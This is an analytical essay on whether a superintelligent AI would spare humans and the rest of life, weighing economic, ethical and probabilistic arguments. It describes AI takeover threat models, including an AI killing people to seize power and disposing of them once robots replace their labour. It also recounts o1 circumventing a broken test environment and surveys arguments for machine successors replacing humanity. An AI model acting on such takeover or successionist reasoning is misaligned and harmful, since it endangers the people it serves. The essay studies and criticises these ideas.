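The environmental journalist Andrew Revkin proposed a different reason in October 2026. He argued that AI needs energy and information, and that a living planet will always contain more information than a dead one. Every species is the result of a long series of evolutionary experiments, which continue today. An AI looking for new materials or medicines might therefore value a thriving biosphere and conserve its species, including humans.

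Revkin put the idea to Google's Gemini, which generated three objections. Evolution may be too slow to interest an AI that works at computer speed. Once the AI had recorded living things thoroughly, it might not need the originals. And it might gain more from using the Earth's matter and energy than it would lose in biological data.

The second objection is the most damaging, because one part of the recording, the DNA, would take up very little space. A well-known estimate is that there are 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms. If the average genome had a billion letters, at two bits each, one genome from every species would fill about 2.2 million gigabytes, or fewer than a hundred large hard drives. Finding the species would be far more work than storing their DNA, since biologists have named only a minority of them, but a planet full of robots could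 do it. In *AI 2027*, people and wildlife are gone even though the machines keep this kind of archive.

A genome doesn't record what a whale learns from its mother, or how thousands of species of soil microbes affect one another. Revkin asked whether an AI could be confident of modelling relationships that people barely understand, and Gemini replied that the quickest way to learn what some systems will do is to let them run. That is a good reason to keep some living ecosystems. Gemini also suggested that a perfect simulation would need a computer equivalent to the planet, but an AI would need such a simulation only if its goal were to know everything.

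A research collection can also be small. As a rough rule in ecology, the number of species in an area grows with about the fourth root of its size. By that rule, reserves covering 1% of the land would keep about a third of its species, and 0.01% would keep about a tenth. An AI that wanted variety would get most of what it wanted from the first few reserves.

*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, offers a better argument for keeping more than that. It points out that an AI about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and may later regret what it destroyed. The letter allows that the AI might be able to resurrect the biosphere, but suggests that destroying it and bringing it back could take more resources than sparing it. This reason to wait is strongest for an AI that knows how little it knows, and weakens as the AI learns more.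 Humans are also only one species out of millions. They may be unusually interesting, but an AI curious about people would not need eight billion of them, or need to let them choose how to live.

### Useful people and the limits of trade

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock says he thinks an AI would be foolish to get rid of people, because they already work late building data centres and power stations and mining rare metals, and believe they came up with the idea themselves. He adds that machines do best in a cold vacuum and have no use for a wet planet, so humans and the materials they dig up are almost the only things on Earth that would be valuable to them.

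That describes 2026 fairly well. But Stock also sketches how an AI could dispose of people if it wanted to. It would first cooperate with them for about a century while they trained robots to do everything humans do, and after that it would no longer need them. His argument therefore works in the period when machines depend on people, which is also when Butler's and Sable's restraint would hold.

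Economists have a more general argument, which might seem to apply even to people who are worse than machines at everything. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at every task. Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute:

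| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Time for 30 of each, alone | Time for 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is much faster than Sylvania at making buns but only somewhat faster at making hot dogs. It therefore bakes 30 extra buns in 8 hours and trades them for 15 hot dogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs instead of 20 hours making the buns. The trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

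If an AI took Freedonia's place and people took Sylvania's, there should always be some job worth leaving to people. But the example takes the Sylvanians' existence for granted. It leaves out the resources needed to feed them and what else Freedonia could do with their country.

If a robot can do a day's work for $2 in electricity and wear, no employer will pay a person more than $2 for the same work. If a day's food costs $10, the person can starve despite having a job that benefits both worker and employer. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not whether anyone earns enough to eat.

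The comparison is even worse for humans when it includes land. Feeding one person takes about a fifth of a hectare of cropland. Solar panels on the same land would supply about 74 kilowatts on average, enough to run 74 one-kilowatt robots day and night. To be worth feeding, a person would have to produce as much as those robots, minus the cost of building and maintaining the robots and the panels. Some people might manage that for a while, but it is hard to see how most could.

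Yudkowsky compares humans to horses, whose comparative advantage did not save them when cars arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, many of them kept because people liked them.

#### What would happen to wages

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* sets out the argument with a standard formula for an economy's output:

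output = A × L^a × K^b

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and the exponents a and b measure how much each contributes. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, so

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, land accounts for the remaining 0.1. If AI workers then multiply the labour supply by a thousand and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6% of its original level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by only half, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. If technology also doubles, the wage doesn't fall.

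It isn't obvious that wages would collapse. The argument that they eventually would relies on technology having limits. Epoch AI calculates that productivity growth of just 1% a year would, after 30,000 years, multiply output per worker by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Productivity growth therefore has to stop at some point, and after that every additional AI worker pushes wages down. In the past, wages could not stay below what a person needs to live, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. With AI workers, the floor is whatever it costs to run an AI. Epoch AI guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

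People may keep manual jobs long after machines take over other work. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to copy a person's work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the old observation that moving and handling things, which people find easy, can take far more computation than mathematics does. People would keep these jobs indefinitely only if computing power stopped growing or no amount of it could do the work, and neither condition fits an expanding machine economy.

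Low wages need not mean hunger, though. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much richer even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. *AGI will not make labor worthless* likewise argues that humans, unlike horses, control the wealth that automation will create.

That is the better reason for optimism, but it depends on property rights rather than comparative advantage, and those rights last only if machines continue to respect them or people can enforce them. Pueyo's firms without human owners would undermine them gradually. An AI takeover would end them at once, and the AI would then have no need to buy what grows on land it could take for nothing. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some guarantee of their safety, but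 that the gains from trade don't supply that guarantee.

### One part in two billion

Many people who expect superintelligence to be harmless point to the size of the solar system. Why would machines bother with the Earth when there is so much else? The Earth's share of the Sun's output is easy to work out. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the Earth blocks a disc of that sphere:

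share = π × (Earth's radius)² ÷ (4π × distance²)

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose very little energy.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77.18, but he won't send it to you just because he can afford it. He might spend $77 on something he wanted, but mostly because he wanted it, not because he was rich. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted, so it would need a reason to leave the gap and to place it where sunlight would reach the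 Earth.

This is correct, and it also shows why Gemini was wrong to tell Revkin that machines' loss from leaving the biosphere intact "drops to zero" once they have power from space. Even a very small loss is enough to decide against sparing the biosphere if the machines have no reason to spare it. But if they have any reason at all, it matters a great deal that the loss is small. Someone who cared about you even slightly might well send you $77 if it were a two-billionth of their money.

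Yudkowsky's essay also has to explain why machines would try to take all the sunlight. MIRI gives a commercial answer. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and training a system to solve hard problems also trains it to keep going when it meets obstacles. In the essay's example, a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1, the computer that o1 was supposed to break into hadn't started. The model found a way to start it and had it print the answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI would keep seeking more energy after the task was done.

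The comparison with Arnault also understates how much the machines would give up at first by sparing the Earth. The figure of one part in 2.2 billion applies to machines that already surround the Sun. An economy that used all the sunlight falling on the Earth would have to double 31 more times to reach that stage. At the beginning, all the mines and factories are on the Earth, and leaving it alone would mean giving up most of what the machines have.

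An AI that planned ahead would count that sacrifice as a delay. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would delay the machines' expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. In a discussion below his notes, he puts the delay from not wrecking the Earth at under three years, and probably under one. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so every delay loses some of them for good, but he thinks the loss would be around a billionth of everything the machines could eventually have. The delay would matter more to an impatient AI, or to one racing against others, since a rival that didn't stop to build shelters could get ahead.

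### Caring a little

Even AIs that cared only faintly about people might spare them if doing so took only a billionth of the AIs' resources. This is the main reason Greenblatt doesn't expect an AI takeover to kill everyone. By takeover he means that AIs working against their makers' intentions seize effectively all power. If that happened, he guesses that about half of all people would die and that there would be a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. He describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, but unlike most people who make such estimates, he explains how he reached his numbers.

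He considers three ways people could die, which contribute to the chance of extinction roughly as follows:

- **Industrial growth, 15%.** Machines boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart, and don't care enough to keep people alive while they do it.
- **The takeover itself, 5%.** Killing people helps the AI to gain power or keep it.
- **A wish to kill or alter people, 4%.** Humans feature so heavily in training that an AI might end up with strange preferences about them.

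These add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

A little kindness protects people mainly from the first of these dangers. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, perhaps because of impatience or a race. Together these give about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. But a slight preference for human survival would not stop an AI from killing people who threatened its hold on power.

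Some readers of Greenblatt's notes think he underrates the danger that an AI would kill many people while taking power. One points out that leaders of human coups usually limit the killing because they want a country to rule, whereas an AI would have no use for subjects. Greenblatt replies that an AI can often build up power gradually, and that mass killing along the way would only provoke resistance. He notes that the killing at the end of *AI 2027* does almost nothing to help the AI take over. By this reasoning, the risk is highest for an AI strong enough to attempt a takeover but not to be sure of succeeding.

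#### Where the motive would come from

The 85% combines two different reasons AIs might keep people alive. In a later comment, Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%, where "enough" means spending at least a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He puts the chance that trade would give them the incentive at about 75%, provided they care about such trade and nobody else offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one held. Most of his optimism therefore comes from trade, and without it the figure would be about 35%.

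Machines might spare humans as part of a trade with someone other than the people whose lives are at stake. The other party could be aliens the machines meet later, who turn out to like humans. The trade could also be "acausal", meaning that two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other wants and act on it, expecting the other to do the same. For example, humans who had built a friendly AI in another branch of reality might reward machines like these for sparing people here.

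A survival estimate based on these reasons depends on many assumptions. One reader gives the whole set only a 10 to 15% chance of working, nearly all of it from aliens, arguing that if humanity loses in most branches, the survivors elsewhere will have little to offer. Another thinks the buyers might prefer a pristine copy in storage, or a pleasant zoo, to free people on a living Earth. Scanned minds that nobody runs would be cheaper still, and easier to sell to a wide range of customers.

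The dispute over the AI's own kindness is mostly about what it means to care "a little" about humans. A critic writes that if you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI that mildly preferred a universe with humans in it might still prefer one more galaxy of computers, since even a billionth of what it could reach is a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would accept small losses for humans' sake, and that people often care in this way. For example, even most people who judge everything by its consequences wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

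Another reader estimates how much computation an AI would give up by sparing one person. On the reader's cautious estimate of how much computing advanced machines could get out of a kilogram of matter, the matter needed to support one person could perform about 10^39 operations every second. All the computers in the world today would need around 3 billion years to perform that many. The calculation assumes an AI that wants as much computation as possible and nothing else, which is the point at issue.

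*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* uses cows as an example to make the case for AI kindness. People care a little about what actual cows want, and don't kill them for insignificant reasons. But people slaughter around 300 million cattle a year, because they consider beef a significant enough reason. The example supports Greenblatt's distinction, since a little caring protects the weak from being destroyed for almost nothing, but not when they have something the strong want.

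AIs might not resemble people in this respect. Greenblatt thinks they are fairly likely to develop a small amount of such concern without special effort. His critics say this generalises from a single example, humans, who evolved in groups where considering others was an advantage. Both views have some merit, because today's AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and so are not minds picked at random, but nobody knows how much of what they pick up would survive if they redesigned themselves.

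#### Survival on whose terms

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI with a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", which its billions of other preferences would distort. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might likewise edit humans. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

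These are mostly objections to the idea that the future would be good. Edited or confined people would not be extinct, except in the sense that enough editing might leave nobody recognisably human. The bioengineered creatures in the imitation offices of *AI 2027* are an extreme case. Greenblatt counts such changes as death when people haven't agreed to them, but he doesn't count becoming a digital copy as death if the person accepts it. Someone who thinks a copy isn't the same person would have to raise Greenblatt's estimates.

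His reasoning is much less reassuring about other life. Keeping people in shelters takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth, he writes, so an AI with only a slight concern for humans could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere around them. The shelters would have to contain a source of food, such as crops, and the bacteria that live in human guts. Everything else would survive only if people asked for it and the AI was willing to use the extra resources. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as humans would have a direct reason to keep the oceans and forests, but one reader observes that this would take far more resources, so the AI's kindness would be less likely to be enough.

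### Whether machines and life would merge

These arguments all treat machines and living things as separate parties, one of which decides the fate of the other. The astrobiologist Sara Walker doesn't accept that separation. Gardels reports in *From Biosphere To Technosphere* that she sees technology as the latest stage of a single lineage that began with the origin of life. She writes that technology does not replace life because it is itself life. Single cells have joined into multicellular organisms at least 25 separate times, and she thinks societies and their machines are now joining in a similar way, as "a biosphere becoming a technosphere".

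Walker may well be right that machines descend from living things, since computers exist because brains do and brains exist because cells do, but her definition of life doesn't protect anyone. If a planet covered in self-repairing machines counts as living, then life would continue after the last bacterium died, and the fourth of the five claims would be false only because the meaning of "life" had changed.

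Her comparison with multicellular life is more useful. Cells didn't disappear when they formed bodies, because the bodies were made of them. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria and have lasted inside other cells for well over a billion years. They have lost most of their genes and can no longer live independently, but they persist because the cell can't easily do without them. People and other organisms might last in the same way inside a machine civilisation if they kept a function that no artificial part could perform with as few resources. This kind of merger brings back the problem of upkeep, and the survivors might differ from free human beings at least as much as mitochondria differ from bacteria.

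Turner uses similar language for a different idea. His "technobiosphere" would join a working biosphere and a working technosphere with new feedback loops, so that industry responds to the damage it does. In his main example, the carbon cycle, people would control emissions and plant forests to keep the climate steady. He wants the Earth to stay habitable for all forms of life, and his proposal would protect the most of any discussed here. But it doesn't follow from anything machines would want. Turner thinks that the work of bringing technology back within the biosphere "is on us", and that it needs a system of global environmental government that doesn't yet exist. People would have to build that system while the technosphere still depended on them.

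## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Almost everyone agrees that killing 8.3 billion people would be terrible. They disagree about whether the absence of humans afterward would be a further loss, and whether thriving machines could make up for it.

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, a process, from being extinct, a condition, much as dying differs from being dead. In 2025 Torres used this distinction to sort views on human extinction into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On *further-loss views*, it also destroys something beyond the lives of the people who die, such as the happiness of future generations, or art and science. On *pro-extinctionist views*, the world would be better without people.

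The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the third outcome adds 83 million deaths to the second's 8.2 billion. For an equivalence theorist, those added deaths are about 1% of the harm. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than all the deaths before it, because it also prevents every future generation. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people are still to come if the population stays steady, people live to 100 and the species lasts another ten million years. That is about 60,000 for each person now alive.

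The pro-extinctionist David Benatar argues that being born always harms a person, because every life contains pain and nobody misses the pleasures of a life that never began. Others want to end the damage people do to nature. Nearly all pro-extinctionists condemn killing, and Benatar accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children. Groups that want everyone dead, as in one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, are rare.

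| What the superintelligence does | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Most pro-extinctionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Very bad, and the lost future may be worse than the deaths | The killing is very bad, but the world is better afterwards |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Very bad either way | Bad because it cuts lives short, but the world is better afterwards |
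| Persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children | Not bad | Very bad | Good |

Most published scenarios belong in the top row, where all three groups condemn what the AI does. The groups disagree most about the bottom row. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", whereas an equivalence theorist sees nothing wrong with it if nobody is forced. Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view, adds that a violent extinction would involve a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because the last people would know that there would be no future generations.

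Further-loss views can also count in favour of machine successors. If the things lost would be happiness, science or moral choice, machines might supply them. Bostrom has defined "humanity" as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. Under definitions like these, a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. People who say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore want very different futures.

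### The case for machine successors

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and denied that this would be oblivion. He explained the steps to Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired. In his scenario, robots do every job better than people by about 2040, and taxes on robot-run companies pay for everyone's lifelong retirement. Some companies move factories to the asteroids. One goes bankrupt, and its unsupervised machines compete, evolve and eventually take over the Earth. Moravec expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

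Hans Moravec gave several reasons to welcome replacement by machines. He argued that sooner or later a comet or an unstable Sun will cause a disaster that biological people can't survive. He also expected the machines to be interested in their origins, and thought they may recreate past people in simulations. Above all, he called the robots "a continuation of us" and argued that they would no more make humanity extinct than children make their parents extinct. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

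The comparison with children ignores the fact that, in these scenarios, the machines kill people. Children do not usually kill their parents, and talent would not excuse a generation that did. Moravec also told Platt that the free market would give people a choice, since nobody has to buy a robot. But people who bought a cleaning robot would not have agreed to a takeover by distantly related machines from the asteroid belt.

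Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains in China, expected the question to start a war. In *The Artilect War*, he calls godlike machines "artilects" and the people who want to build them "Cosmists". Cosmists find human concerns trivial beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and building artilects gives them a religion compatible with science. He told Vice that they think normal human life is "pathetic". Their opponents, the "Terrans", call them selfish for risking the lives of people who never agreed to it.

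De Garis called himself highly ambivalent, and his audiences usually split between 60/40 and 40/60 when he asked them to vote. His forecast that the war would kill billions is weak because he got it by extending a graph of deaths in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He also calculated that a hand-held artilect could process 10^24 times as many bits per second as a brain. That speed might make it powerful, but it isn't a reason to think the artilect's existence matters more.

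A more recent argument comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, because:

1. no government or organisation can give humanity a single plan;
2. researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works;
3. they won't stop at the human level;
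4. over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Even if all four claims are true, they don't make succession good. To argue that it is good, Sutton turned to the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. He thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Patel replied that kinship guarantees very little, since the Nazis were human and nobody would calmly hand power to a new generation of them.

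Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That concession is hard to reconcile with his argument, because if humanity can't agree on a plan, some people will refuse to be replaced, and a complete succession would have to be imposed on them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports another of his arguments, that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. If the AIs can suffer or have interests of their own, he may well be right, but freeing them wouldn't require humanity to die out.

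Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York whose guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is only a torch carrying its flame. He thought people should let AI replace them if it could carry the flame further and feel bliss that people can't imagine. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that human extinction would be acceptable because human writing had trained the AIs, so the human spirit would live on, but by that reasoning extinction would also be acceptable if only a library survived.

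In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as approval of replacing humans. But Musk did not say in the post what would happen to people afterwards, and he continued to highlight the risks of AI, according to *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

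Some technologists want people to become the machines, by merging with them or by uploading their minds. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "successionism" obscures this group, which wants transformed humans, rather than newly built AIs, to inherit the world. Torres counts much of this group as pro-extinctionist too. Torres thinks those who hope ordinary humans will live alongside their successors are fooling themselves, because the successors would find humans useless and in the way. Torres may be right, but being too hopeful about coexistence is different from wanting humans to die out.

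### Whether the machines would be conscious

Faggella's argument depends on machines having experiences. If they have none, replacing people with them would put out the flame he wants to spread, which is the ending George Eliot's narrator foresaw.

As a schoolboy, Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. This is a good argument that some machine could be conscious, provided the parts do everything that neurons do. The argument is much weaker for machines that don't copy a brain, such as today's AI systems.

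For robots in general, Moravec relied on behaviour. He told Platt that a robot could be programmed to act conscious and to claim that it was, and then nobody could prove otherwise. But a robot programmed to make that claim would make it whether or not it felt anything, so the claim would not be evidence of consciousness. Language models raise a similar problem, since they learn from text in which conscious people describe their experiences. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec predicted that robots would "not long remain soulless", because they would increasingly make their own decisions and develop purposes, but a machine might do both without feeling anything.

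In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander wants AI successors to have more than consciousness. He observes that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing like them, and that AIs may not need them. He would be more willing to accept successors that were clearly separate individuals, and he also cares whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal would preserve the study of physics, because even an AI that only makes paperclips needs it to build better machines, but music might not survive.

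Uncertainty about machine consciousness is a reason to keep people alive, even for someone who cares only about Faggella's flame. As long as people exist alongside machines, experience continues even if the machines have none. If machines replaced people, experience would continue only if the machines were conscious, which nobody knows how to check, and nobody could reverse a mistake. Conscious machines might also be miserable, because the competition Moravec expected in space would favour machines that outwitted their rivals, whether or not they were happy.

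### Whether a good successor excuses killing

Total utilitarians judge a world by the sum of the wellbeing in it, so they might conclude that replacement was worth the deaths if the machines were conscious, happy and extremely numerous. By some estimates, 10^58 or more digital people could one day exist.

Greenblatt estimates that if the machines left the Earth alone and spared people, they would lose only around a billionth of everything they could have. But a billionth of 10^58 lives is 10^49, far more than 8.3 billion, so anyone who strictly adds up wellbeing would have to approve of killing everyone even for that billionth.

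Many people would take this as a reason to reject the theory. It treats people as containers for happiness that may be replaced whenever larger ones become available. Hardly anyone thinks a couple may kill a grandmother to make room for twins, even if the twins would have longer and happier lives. The value of creating good lives doesn't make it permissible to end existing ones. An equivalence theorist would go further and deny that never creating the digital people would be a loss.

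*Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacement even by machines that would produce more total wellbeing. Its author would rather see our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if more slowly. The essay accepts building a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but only as second best. Some readers objected that anyone who approves of apes having evolved into humans should approve of a faster version of the same process. But people can be glad of a result without approving of how it came about, just as someone whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad to exist and still think the war that displaced them was wrong.

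Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, argues that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, would presumably object, since in 2015 he accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. But people refuse to die for one another's benefit all the time without anyone calling it prejudice, and humans who refuse to die for machines are claiming the same right. Page would have a point if humans claimed the much larger right to mistreat conscious machines for not being human.

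Samuel concedes that humans won't look the same in a million years, so keeping the species exactly as it is isn't a realistic alternative. The writer David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says he used to believe in replacement and still finds the arguments compelling, because no law of science makes humans permanently superior to machines. But the superiority of machines wouldn't settle the moral question, since people who are better at nearly everything than their neighbours still have no right to kill them.

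### Animals, species and ecosystems

Moravec, de Garis and Sutton mostly compare machines with people. Torres (2022), in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, argued that superintelligence is also an environmental risk, because the reasons to think it might kill every human apply to the whole biosphere. An AI with the goal of world peace, for example, might destroy all life because that would end all conflict. Torres wanted a protest movement modelled on the climate group Extinction Rebellion to push for strict regulation of research on such systems, or a complete halt to it. By 2025, Torres had become quite sceptical of the arguments that AI would kill everyone.

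The 2022 argument is right that a goal that leaves out people usually leaves out whales and forests too, though destroying the whole biosphere would take far more machinery. The environmental risk is in one way wider than Torres suggested, because an AI that did exactly what people wanted could still destroy most wild nature if people wanted cheap land more than forests.

How bad it would be for machines to replace the biosphere depends on what has moral standing. If only beings that can feel matter, the deaths of birds and chimpanzees count but those of trees and bacteria don't. Some people who hold this view might even see a benefit in the end of wild animals, because most wild animals die young, often painfully. *Biocentrists* think every living thing has a good of its own, and *ecocentrists* value species and ecosystems for their own sake, so for both, a forest matters even if nobody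 ever sees it.

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth, who spends his final days destroying every living thing he can reach. No other people are left for him to harm, so anyone who still thinks he acts wrongly must believe that nature matters apart from its use to people. If he did this to clear space for happy machine minds, the machines could easily outweigh the forests on a view that adds up wellbeing. An ecocentrist would count the machines as a separate good that doesn't make up for the loss of the forests.

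The environmental reason for pro-extinctionism also fails in these scenarios. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children so that the rest of life can recover. A mechanosphere that covered the land with factories would remove people but then do more damage to the rest of life than they did. Lovelock's machines, which keep forests to cool the planet, would be an exception, though only for a time.

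Parfit's comparison applies differently to the biosphere. If machines killed everything except the microbes deep underground, life would survive, but plants and animals might never return. The first animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes, and the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for complex life in about one billion years. Evolution might go faster the second time if some of the surviving microbes had complex cells. Otherwise, most of what people value in the living world would be permanently lost even though microbes survived.

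## How much the scenarios prove and how likely people think extinction is

How bad it would be for machines to replace people and other life is a separate question from how likely it is, and the published scenarios are less useful for judging likelihood than their detail suggests. If nobody can find a contradiction in a scenario, or a step that physics forbids, then its ending can come about in at least one way. This answers the claim that AI couldn't possibly cause extinction, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is, because a scenario leaves out all the other ways things could go.

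Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, since each added event is one more thing that has to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though the combined outcome can't happen without the suspension. *AI 2027* acknowledges that "much of this is guesswork". Details such as the committee vote and the robot zones can make the scenario convincing, but they are the parts most likely to be wrong.

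### Multiplying the five claims

The probability that several claims are all true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if the first two are true, and so on. The percentages here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Claim | Chance, if the claims above it are true | Chance that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
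| AI improves itself to superintelligence | 80% | 80% |
| Machines become self-sufficient | 70% | 56% |
| Humans die | 30% | 17% |
| Other life dies | 20% | 3.4% |
| The machine world persists | 50% | 1.7% |

These guesses make the full outcome a tenth as likely as human extinction, even though they aren't especially sceptical about AI. Even someone who gave each of the five claims a 90% chance would get only 59% for all five together. The table slightly understates the chance of human extinction, because it covers only one order of events. An AI might kill everyone before machines could sustain themselves, or people might starve in a robot economy that never produced a superintelligence.

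In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He got this figure by multiplying the probabilities he gave to six premises, which ranged from 40% to 95%. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Existential catastrophe, as he uses the term, includes a future where people are alive but have permanently lost control.

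Multiplying probabilities along a chain like this can badly mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, assumed a 50% chance of clearing each, and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably strong enough to clear the sixth, so the later chances should have been higher. Similarly, human extinction would look more likely in a world where machines already run every mine and power station than it does today.

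Defenders of the scenarios also reply that many paths lead to the same end. If there are *n* independent paths, each with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten paths to extinction were independent and each had a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%. The paths in these scenarios aren't independent, since most of them need capable robots and an AI with the wrong goals. Suppose all ten depend on one shared step that has a 10% chance, and each then has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each path still has a 2% chance, but the total falls to about 9%, and adding more paths that depend on the same step could never raise it above 10%. This limit matters most for the biosphere. There may be many ways to kill all humans, but every path to a planet with only machines requires killing the microbes deep underground.

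Soares argued in 2022 that survival, rather than extinction, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival required three successes with a 70% chance each, its probability would be only 34%. Whether to treat survival or extinction as the outcome that requires several steps depends on what would happen if nobody did anything special about AI, and optimists and pessimists disagree about that from the start.

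Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To be that sure of a conclusion that depends on all three questions, he would have to be about 99.8% sure of his answer to each.

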